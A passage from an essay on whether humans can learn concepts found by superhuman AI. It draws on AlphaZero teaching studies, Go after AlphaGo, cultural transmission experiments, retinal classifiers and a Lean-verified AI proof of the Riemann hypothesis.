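He illustrates this with the Turing test, in which a computer program tries to pass for a human in conversation. People can exchange only a limited number of bits in a conversation, so a finite table could list every possible conversation along with a suitable next reply. A program that looked up its replies in this table would pass the test, but the table would be too big to fit in the observable universe. Similarly, a person could in principle learn any finite concept by memorising a list, but that doesn't mean they could do so in practice.

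Aaronson's discussion of prime numbers applies even more directly to concept 23. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. Anyone could define a larger one as "the first prime after that", and a computer would eventually find it, but mathematicians wouldn't have said they knew it. Aaronson explains that they had a fast way to write out the digits of the first number but no fast way that was certain to work for the second. Similarly, the phrase "whatever this part of AlphaZero's network computes" can identify concept 23 exactly without enabling anyone to grasp it.

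He suggests that knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge means having a method for answering a wide range of questions in a reasonable time. This fits the working account of concepts, which says that having a concept is partly being able to sort new cases. A player who needed a thousand years to sort a single position would not have that ability in any useful sense.

Complexity theory, the field Aaronson draws on, mainly studies how the time and other resources needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets larger. One objection is that growth rates alone don't tell us whether a particular problem takes too long. The time needed to learn a patternless category grows exponentially with the number of features, yet a category with 20 features takes only 12 days to read. Aaronson raises a similar problem about chess. Perfect play on an ordinary board might take about 10^60 steps, but that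 number is fixed, so it has no growth to measure. He replies that growth rates are usually a good guide in practice. For human learners, we can compare the time required directly with the length of a life, and 35,000 years is too long whatever the growth rate.

For anyone deciding what to teach the grandmaster, a concept that would take astronomically long to learn is as good as unlearnable. This still isn't cognitive closure, because a longer life or a faster way of learning would help. Boudry and colleagues would call it a soft limit.

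The effort required may also turn out to be much smaller than it seems. Aaronson asks whether 432,150 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. This is generally hard to answer for large numbers, but anyone who notices that this one ends in 0 can answer at once. Similarly, a person can see immediately that 1,001 pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only 1,000 holes, but he describes programs that test one arrangement after another to find out.

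No general method can find the shortest description of every concept, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. If researchers have only a billion-bit description of concept 23, they know that this description is too long to teach, but they usually can't rule out that someone will find one short enough for a single lesson.

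## What have experts learned from machines that outperform them?

A teacher can give a lesson on concept 23 without a short description of it. Schut and colleagues used mathematics to pick concepts out of AlphaZero's network without knowing what the concepts were. They then taught the concepts to grandmasters through examples, without definitions.

### Extracting a concept that nobody has named

AlphaZero's network evaluates positions and suggests moves. A search procedure uses these suggestions to explore possible continuations, and AlphaZero plays the first move of the line it selects. Schut and colleagues assumed that there is usually a reason for choosing one line over another, and that this reason is reflected in the network's activations.

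They represented a concept as a direction in the space of activations, written as a vector v with one weight for each unit in a layer. The weighted sum of the activations shows how strongly the concept is present in a position. If a plan builds up the concept, this total should be at least as high at every move of the preferred line as at the same move of a rejected line. They looked for the smallest weights that meet this condition:

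minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t ≤ T

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines, T is the number of moves the researchers compared, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping this sum small pushes most weights to zero, so the concept depends on few units. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

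Taken literally, the formula has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every condition and has the smallest possible weights. A working version has to exclude that vector, for example by requiring the preferred line to score higher by at least 1. If a layer had only two units, with activations (3, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 2) in the rejected one, the smallest solution under that requirement would be v = (0.5, 0), which ignores the second unit.

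Many vectors are consistent with a single comparison, so Schut and colleagues compared each preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different moves. They also chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. These positions were more likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a direction in activation space, and AlphaZero may use others.

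### Filtering the candidates

Many of the vectors weren't useful for teaching. Some represented ideas that players already know, which is unsurprising given how many human concepts *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had found in the network. Others applied to only one position.

To find the useful concepts, the researchers first tried to teach each one to another network. They collected positions that fitted the concept and split them at random into a training set and a test set. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20 percent of the positions. They trained it to copy the finished program's choices on the training set, then checked how often the two agreed on the test set. The same student improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through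 the training set, a student could reach a level on the concept that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed 17,184 positions through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered, a number called the rank. (North and east are independent of each other, but north-east is a combination of the two.) In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for positions from AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. The researchers treat this as a rough sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games don't. A larger rank shows that the games are different but not that the difference makes them better, since games between beginners might also cover directions that grandmasters' games never do.

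To score a concept, they rebuilt its vector from the main directions in human games, then from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the error with the human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error for every number of directions they used, which removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 would pass both.

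The 97.6 percent figure doesn't measure the share of AlphaZero's concepts that people can't learn, because no human had tried to learn the discarded concepts. The teachability stage also threw out concepts that the student already knew and those that fitted only one position.

### Four champions and 103 puzzles

All four grandmasters had been world champions or held a title at the time. Each first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

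| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The published paper gives the fourth player's improvement as 6 percentage points, which would be right for a score of 7 out of 16, but the improvement for 7 out of 15 is 9 points.

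In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5, let Black attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The detour weakens the black king by drawing the pawn forward, though it appears only to give Black a free move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

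Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. The combination surprised the grandmaster, who called it useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues also found that this concept was linked to ones people had already labelled, such as gaining space and recapturing pieces. So the concept may have been new to chess but made up of familiar parts. Fodor could argue that the grandmasters' minds could already express it, and that AlphaZero's examples only showed them it was worth using.

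The overall improvement is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported standard error implies. The grandmasters did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. They gained an average of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That seems too small, because any set of changes that fits these counts and this average would give a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain could still be statistically significant, though by a much narrower margin. If the scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least 8 of the 10 would have risen about 5 percent of the time.

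The evidence that the players learned any particular concept is even weaker than the evidence that they learned something. On the concept with the queen sacrifice, the grandmaster's score rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4. A player who had learned nothing and found AlphaZero's move a quarter of the time, as the four players did at the start, would still have about a 26 percent chance of scoring at least 2 out of 4.

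The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who spent the same time on the puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's analysis. Such a group would have helped separate learning the concepts from getting used to the puzzles or looking harder for strange moves.

A player can choose AlphaZero's move without grasping the concept behind it. One grandmaster explained a quiet queen move by saying what it prevented and which pawn advance it prepared. Someone who has a concept can make inferences of this kind, but the grandmaster had access to AlphaZero's analysis. Changing the position, for example by removing the pawn on h6, and asking whether the plan still worked would have been a stronger test of understanding.

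The selection of concepts matters most for the debate about closure. The grandmasters saw only concepts that had already been taught successfully to another network, which excluded any that only the finished AlphaZero could use. That network was an earlier version of AlphaZero, so it may have learned easily some concepts that people would find very hard, and the reverse. Because the study searched for concepts that people could learn, its results can't be used to estimate how many they couldn't.

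### Go after AlphaGo

The records of professional Go provide a much larger sample, though no researcher controlled what the players were taught. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate the chance of winning after each player's move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. A move's score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move with a 52 percent chance of winning scores 97 if KataGo's choice has a 55 percent chance.

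The quality of human Go play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other superhuman programs appeared over the following year.

Players also began to depart earlier from sequences played in past games. In each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that made the whole sequence different from every earlier game in their records. Before AlphaGo, these new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the difference was only about 0.09 points, because new moves had improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6.

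Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had simply memorised what their computers recommended. When they excluded the roughly 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest had still improved. So had moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. Replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's recommendations had improved as well. Finally, they added 600,000 moves from a program's games to the records and dated them just before AlphaGo's victory, so that copied ideas would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty barely changed.

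Memorising whole openings can't explain all of this. Memorising sequences for one corner of the board might explain more of it, because a player can reuse them even when the overall position is new. But a player who knows when to use a sequence has learned more than the moves.

The cause of the change is harder to establish, because every professional lived through the same period and there is no comparison group without access to the programs. Shin and colleagues leave open whether playing new moves made people better or whether something else caused both the new moves and the improvement. Still, the sudden rise came at just this point after a long flat stretch, so it is hard to believe that the programs had nothing to do with it. Lee Sedol said that AlphaGo's moves had made him wonder whether the ones he knew were right.

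The Go players learned without anyone looking inside a network. They could try a move, see how the program rated it and play on, thousands of times over several years. The chess champions had only a few examples and a fixed, fairly short time to study them. But because nobody tried to teach the Go players a particular concept, we can't tell from the records which of the program's concepts they acquired.

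### Passing a machine's strategy from person to person

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers knew exactly what the machine had found. They recruited 1,155 people online to play a game on a network of 12 nodes joined by links. Each player made 10 moves, and each move along a link won or lost points. Players who always took the best immediate reward could score up to 2,000 points (10 × 200). The better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach a part of the network where each move earned 400, for a total of up to 2,650 (7 × 400 − 3 × 50).

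A simple learning program found this strategy after about five minutes of training on 1,000 networks. The researchers also set up 15 human-only groups, each with five generations of eight players. Of these 600 people, one discovered the strategy and four others learned it from that person.

In 15 other groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. People in later generations each chose a player from the previous generation to learn from. They knew the players' scores but not which players were machines. They watched the chosen player's moves, copied them, and then tried the same network themselves. Afterwards they played new networks, and the next generation could learn from those games.

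In 9 of the 15 groups, at least some people in every generation used the machines' strategy, even though the last several generations had no machine to watch. In the other 6, people picked it up at first and then lost it. In each later generation of these groups, about 30 to 50 percent of people described the strategy in writing, although nobody had explained it to them. They also used it on networks they had never seen, so many of them had learned a general rule and could state it.

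The rule is easy, however. People have long known that accepting a loss now can bring a larger gain later, and most of the players would have understood the advice in one sentence. They lacked a reason to try it in this game. Brinkmann and colleagues chose the game because people were unlikely to find the strategy alone but could learn it. In pilot versions, people either found the strategy without help or couldn't learn it because it required a long and precise series of moves. We therefore can't infer from the 9 successes out of 15 what share of machine strategies people can learn.

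The experiment does show that a strategy can be very hard for people to discover but easy for them to learn. A machine may find an idea first because it can try thousands of bad moves, or because it doesn't share the human dislike of losses. So the fact that a machine found an idea no person had thought of, in Go or anywhere else, is poor evidence that people can't understand it.

### When telling people the rule helps

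The players in these studies learned mainly from watching, but Michie's interest in explanation began with a case where watching was not enough. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) quotes his account of a 1977 conference in Toronto, where Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a program for the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had had the computer work out what to do in every possible position. Players repeatedly tried and failed to beat it, and neither Thompson nor the program could explain its strategy to them.

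The American champion Walter Browne also failed to win with the queen against Thompson's program. He then studied the endgame for a couple of weeks and won when he tried again. His first attempt alone would have seemed to show that even the best humans couldn't master such play.

*Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) describes three standards for machine learning that Michie proposed in 1988. A program meets the weak standard if its predictions improve as it gets more data. To meet the strong standard, it must also state what it has learned in symbols. To meet the ultra-strong standard, it must also teach people well enough that they do better than people who studied only the data.

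Stephen Muggleton and colleagues tested the last standard experimentally in 2018. They measured how comprehensible a rule is by letting people study it briefly, taking it away, and averaging their accuracy at classifying new cases. They reported that people couldn't learn the concept from examples alone but could apply it correctly once they had the definition the program had learned. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the concept was too hard for people.

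*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) uses a similar comparison to measure the effect of an explanation:

effect = (average score with the machine's explanation) − (average score from examples alone)

Learning is ultra-strong only if the effect is positive. We can't calculate the effect for AlphaZero because there were no players who studied without its help, and so no scores to compare with the grandmasters' second scores.

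Explanations can also do harm. Ai (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tested people on simple two-person games. People given a suitable rule that a program had learned did significantly better than those who taught themselves, but people given an unsuitable rule did significantly worse than those with no help.

A rule is suitable if it falls within a "cognitive window". The idea comes from Michie. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes how he considered both how much it takes to represent a program and how much work it takes to run it. A rule can be short enough to memorise and still require more steps than anyone can carry out in their head. A student who tries to use such a rule may give up simpler methods that had been working.

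Finding a good explanation isn't easy to automate, either. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* reports that explanations written by the language models of 2025 were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses what to test next. The failure was in the explanations and doesn't show that people couldn't learn the strategy.

### Seeing what an image classifier sees

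Ophthalmologists can't normally tell whether a photograph of the retina comes from a man or a woman, and they have no reason to try, since they usually know the patient's sex. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) described a network that could do so with an AUROC of 0.93. Given one photograph from each sex, it would correctly tell which was which 93 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

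In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to find a way for people to learn a skill of this kind. They trained a network to classify the photographs and used visualisation tools to see which parts of an image affected its answers. According to a 2023 conference abstract on the work, *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, the images suggested 14 hypotheses about the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers could test these hypotheses without the network.

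They then taught the new features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, the ophthalmologists had done no better than chance, or than 31 people with no expertise. Afterwards they did significantly better, with a very large effect size of 2.63, meaning their average score rose by more than two and a half standard deviations.

Despite years of experience with retinas, the ophthalmologists had not learned to tell male retinas from female ones. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* still states that ophthalmologists can't detect a patient's sex in these photographs above chance, but this is true only of those who haven't been trained to do it.

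Experts may not have learned everything the network had. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that retinal measurements doctors could already name, such as the shape of the optic disc and the paths of the vessels, separate the sexes with an AUROC of about 0.78 in young adults. Networks reach 0.93 to 0.97. Part of the difference may come from patterns that nobody has identified, but the studies used photographs of different groups of people, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

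This is a common problem when researchers use classifiers to teach people. Researchers look for features they can describe, test them, and teach the ones that pass. If the network combines those features with hundreds of faint clues, the ophthalmologists would have learned a simpler concept that often gives the same answer. They would be more skilled, but we still wouldn't know whether anyone could learn the network's own concept.

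### What a failed lesson can show

If even one person learns a concept, it isn't closed to people, as long as the test rules out lucky guesses and the possibility that the person learned a similar concept instead. No number of failures can prove that a concept is closed, because another teacher might succeed.

A failed lesson can still be evidence that a concept is closed, and it is stronger evidence if the lesson was likely to work on a learnable concept. The grandmasters failed to improve on 5 of their 13 concepts. Suppose all 13 were learnable, so that lessons like these fail with 5 out of 13 learnable concepts. If we start out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that a concept is closed, one failure should then raise our estimate to about 22 percent. If the lessons failed with only 5 percent of learnable concepts, one failure would raise it to about 69 percent.

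A bad lesson will probably fail again for the same reason if it is repeated, so it is more informative to change the examples, add an explanation, give the learner more time or find a different learner. Schut and colleagues suggest letting grandmasters play their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why their preferred plans don't work. The Go professionals had a similar opportunity for years.

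Brinkmann and colleagues describe what AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has discovered as unlearnable for people because, unlike AlphaGo's discoveries, it has not yet given people new intuitions. That doesn't prove people can't learn it. People may be unable to form the concepts, or the pattern may be too long to learn, but biologists also have less reason to learn to predict shapes in their heads when the program does it for them. Nobody has run the kind of teaching experiment with AlphaFold that would help decide between these explanations.

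When people learn one machine concept, that is only weak evidence that they can learn the next. Researchers also tend to teach the concepts that seem most learnable, so their results may make machine concepts in general look easier to learn than they are. Someone looking for a concept that is closed to people would have to concentrate on the failures. The five concepts on which the grandmasters didn't improve would be a good place to start, since an earlier version of AlphaZero learned all of them from examples. If strong players still couldn't learn one of the five after years of varied and careful teaching, it would be the best candidate chess has produced for an alien concept.

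## What do AI proofs that mathematicians cannot follow show?

When a chess lesson fails, it may be unclear whether the program had a good reason for its move. Mathematics leaves less room for doubt, because a computer can check a proof that nobody understands. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published it as computer code with a four-page note, and within a day others had confirmed it was correct. Soon afterwards, Maier (2026) observed in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument.

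### A proof without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, is about prime numbers. Primes thin out predictably. Near a large number X, about one number in ln X is prime, so near a million it is about one in 14. The hypothesis implies the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from the prediction. It concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2.

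Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines in Alpöge's release. Maier adds that the code contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments.

The note explains the mathematics only in fragments. According to Maier, the argument derives from a method by Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in another setting using polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity. For example, (x − 2)³ vanishes at 2 with multiplicity three. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating it through a very long chain of theta lifts, an existing tool for turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. He admits he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument.

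Alpöge first said that he had held back a written version because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that three days later he called this figure a "joke" and put the length at 60,000 pages, adding, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". At ten pages a day, reading it would take about 68 years at the first length and 16 at the second. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, still repeated the larger figure on 4 December.

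### What a proof checker verifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. One rule lets the kernel accept B once it has accepted both A and "if A, then B". Applying this rule doesn't require understanding A or B. If the kernel accepts every step, the theorem follows from the axioms, however the author found the proof.

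A kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. If a programmer defined the zeta function wrongly, the kernel might accept a valid proof of something irrelevant. People therefore have to read the definitions, but these are far shorter than the proof.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed, came out the day after Alpöge's release. It lists four things that the communities confirmed:

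- Experts had carefully vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two comparison tools had found that his theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several kernels, including some that outside contributors had written in other programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers are themselves backed by formal proofs, which assume set theory and show that no faulty argument can get past them. Volunteers also searched the code for the word "sorry", which Lean programmers use to mark a step they haven't proved. Maier reports that they found none. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result.

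This is better evidence than mathematicians have for most published theorems, but it doesn't explain anything. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### How much of the length was necessary?

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a shorter proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein reports that its readable edition has about 300,000 lines and its compact edition about 76,000. The original is roughly 57 times as long as the readable edition and more than 220 times as long as the compact one. Six kernels accepted the compact edition.

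Lines of code are a crude measure, and 300,000 of them would still fill 6,000 pages at 50 lines to a page. But any proof gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, and here that limit fell sharply in five days. The theorem didn't require most of the original proof's length, which came from how Claude and Alpöge had written it.

In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests how a machine might produce such a long proof. He proposes measuring how comprehensible a proof is by its size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems that readers are assumed to know. An AI system can make a proof longer by not introducing definitions that would prevent repetition. If a proof uses the same 40-line argument 1,000 times, writing it out each time takes 40,000 lines. Stating it once and citing it in one line each time takes 1,040. The shorter version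 also shows the reader that the 1,000 passages use the same argument.

Good definitions can also make a theorem easier to prove. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem of his own for which the hard part was finding the right framework. Once he had it, the proof took only a few pages of fairly ordinary algebra.

### Telling the obstacles apart

A number theorist might be unable to follow the proof because it is too long, because it is poorly explained, because they lack the background, or because it depends on a concept that people cannot form. A different remedy should work for each of these obstacles.

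If the problem is poor exposition, a good guide should help quickly, and several people have begun writing one. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and locates the main difficulty in a single estimate, an upper bound on certain sums over primes. That bound rules out zeros to the right of the line where the real part is 1/2, and a symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left.

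Rubinstein wrote his guide with the help of three AI systems, and it grew from 164 pages to 265 in a day. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further hypotheses stated in classical terms. It doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright, so readers can see the outline of the argument but must still rely on the Lean code for its core. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

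Missing background is probably a large part of the problem too. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had the widest spread, as if its steps were divided evenly among 12 fields, and 29 percent of the links between its steps crossed fields. Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician and that the sorting was automatic, so the exact figures mean little. But if the proof is this broad, few people could have all the training it requires. A team of specialists might still understand it collectively, as physicists do with the Higgs boson.

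A case for cognitive closure would require people to fail even after these other obstacles were removed. Suppose that number theorists had a short, well-organised proof, knew all the background and could verify each lemma, but still couldn't use the central idea. We could test this by changing an assumption and asking them which step would fail. A harder test would be to ask them to extend the method. The proof covers the zeta function and the related Dirichlet L-functions but, as Maier points out, not the broader families to which mathematicians apply similar hypotheses. Anyone who could adapt the argument to one of those families without Claude's help would have learned what Claude found.

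Nobody has had time to pass or fail such a test. In the two weeks so far, people have shortened the proof, outlined it and named its main tools in terms that number theorists already use. None of this suggests that the proof contains a concept closed to humans.

### Familiar ideas and new constructions

Experts got further in understanding an earlier proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that confines the zeros to a narrower strip instead of a single line. Less than two weeks later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that number theorists had worked out how the proof works, unlike other recent AI proofs. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but this one relied on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn,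 whose techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, from the same month, may be a different kind of case. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, saw a completely new construction in the proof.

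A construction can be new to everyone and still be within human grasp. In complexity theory, it is usually a method for turning one kind of problem into another, and people can follow a method they would never have thought of, as players did with the machines' strategy in the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues. The real test is whether complexity theorists can reuse the construction in their own proofs. If they take much longer to absorb it than number theorists took with the quasi-Riemann proof, the reason may be its novelty, or it may be that the two proofs differ in subject and difficulty.

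### Stranger concepts, or fewer?

A proof that nobody can follow might contain too few ideas, rather than ideas that are too deep for people.

Asvin G. (2026), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, defines a concept as anything that reshapes a search. His example is the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two diagonally opposite corners are removed. If one tried arrangements one at a time, each failure would reveal almost nothing about the rest. But every domino covers one light and one dark square, and the missing corners are the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work.

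People need the idea of colouring because they are bad at trying millions of arrangements. A computer could prove the same result without colouring by searching a board this small exhaustively. Its proof would be correct but enormous, and no amount of study would uncover a deep idea in it. If people form concepts partly to make up for slow computation, a faster searcher may need fewer of them.

Zador thinks something like this happened with the Riemann hypothesis. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the program that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. The comparison is hard to accept as it stands. Asvin G. points out that even a ten-step proof with a hundred choices at each step has 100^10 possible paths. Trying them all at a billion paths a second would take more than 3,000 years, and the Riemann proof has far more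 than ten steps. Claude must have had some way of telling which paths were promising.

Asvin G. calls such a sense of direction an implicit concept. It changes which moves a solver tries first, whereas an explicit concept, such as colouring, adds a new kind of move. A Lean file contains the steps of a proof but not the reasons for choosing them, so Claude may have relied on an implicit concept that no mathematician shares even if the finished proof uses only familiar mathematics. People could then understand every line without learning how Claude found the proof, and researchers would have to study Claude itself to find out.

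Asvin G. also argued that AI systems could not yet create an explicit concept while solving a single problem, as Euler did when he solved the seven bridges of Königsberg puzzle by counting the bridges at each piece of land. If Moshkovitz is right about the Unique Games proof, that claim now looks doubtful. More computing power lets a machine do without some concepts, but the machine may still invent others.

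### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians were in a similar position in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used more than a thousand hours of computer time to prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours.

Appel and Haken assumed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show, for each arrangement, that a map containing it could not be the smallest, because a smaller map would also need five colours. So there is no smallest such map, which means that no map needs five colours.

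A student can understand this argument in an afternoon, but nobody can check all the cases by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that mathematicians were accepting the theorem on something like experimental evidence, because no person could survey the proof. Later work removed much of the practical worry. Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a proof that needed only 633 arrangements in 1997, and Georges Gonthier verified the theorem with a proof checker in 2005.

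Appel and Haken's proof was hard to follow because of its length, but its concepts were all human. It is therefore a good precedent for a proof that people can trust without following every step, but a poor one for a concept beyond human grasp. They could also explain their strategy from the start, which Alpöge cannot yet fully do.

Some long proofs may have no short version. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no computer can decide in general whether a statement is provable. If a computer could calculate, from any theorem's statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, it could decide this by trying every proof up to that limit. No computer can calculate such a limit, so some short theorems have only enormous proofs. People might never follow those proofs, even if every step used concepts they learned at school.

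### Is understanding part of a proof?

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that for most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that made it true. Mathematicians could pass those ideas on, and the ideas helped the subject grow. A proof also gave each reader a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle the reader could work through the proof alone.

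The last point is less damaging to the Riemann proof than it seems. Dozens of people ran the code on their own machines, so they relied on software and hardware, much as an astronomer relies on a telescope, and didn't have to take Alpöge's word. De Toffoli and Duede concede that ordinary proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. If the purpose of a proof is to provide certainty, the Lean code does that better than most papers do.

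Their point about ideas is stronger. A theorem that arrives without its ideas gives mathematicians one more fact to use, but no new method.

Others treat understanding as work that can come later. In a 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, quoted by McBurnett, Terence Tao called for mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion". This includes explaining and refereeing a result until it has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Alpöge says he intends to write the argument up properly, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of its new ideas.

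Both sides agree that people don't yet understand the proof, and much of their disagreement is about what to call it until they do. Tao's view fits how quickly people have shortened and outlined the proof. But it depends on there being a "right proof" to find, and some theorems may have no better proof than a long one.

In Vlerick and Boudry's terms, mathematicians seem to have a true theory without an intuitive grasp of it, as physicists do with quantum superposition. Physicists are better off because they can calculate with Schrödinger's equation and predict what particles will do. Number theorists can rely on the Riemann hypothesis in the thousands of results that assume it, but they can't yet use the ideas behind its proof elsewhere. Mathematicians have also been baffled for only about two weeks, and psychological closure would require their bafflement to be permanent.

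## Do more capable systems form concepts closer to ours or further from them?

Number theorists already had names for the main tools they have so far identified in Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. More capable systems might rely on less familiar ones. If all capable minds tend towards the same concepts, few machine concepts will be beyond human grasp, and cognitive closure will hardly matter in practice. If machines move away from human concepts as they improve, closure is a more serious worry, though people may still be able to learn what the machines know.

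### Learned and learnable concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways concepts could be universal. Universality of learned concepts means that all neural systems end up with the same concepts at sufficient scale, perhaps only if they share an environment or a task. Universality of learnable concepts means that systems may have different concepts but can acquire each other's, given the right explanation.

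If people and machines have the same concepts, people can grasp the machines' concepts. But people can also learn some concepts they don't already have. An English speaker who has never heard of "gezelligheid", for example, can learn the concept from a Dutch friend. Explanatory optimism requires only that people can acquire machines' concepts, so evidence that machines and people have different concepts doesn't refute it.

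The entailment applies to people only if they are among the systems that converge. If convergence required a network larger than the human brain, every machine above that size might share concepts that no person has, and this would not show whether people could learn them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also mention a version in which systems learn concepts in the same order, from simple to complex. A more capable system would then have our concepts and some later ones, but people might still be unable to learn the later ones.

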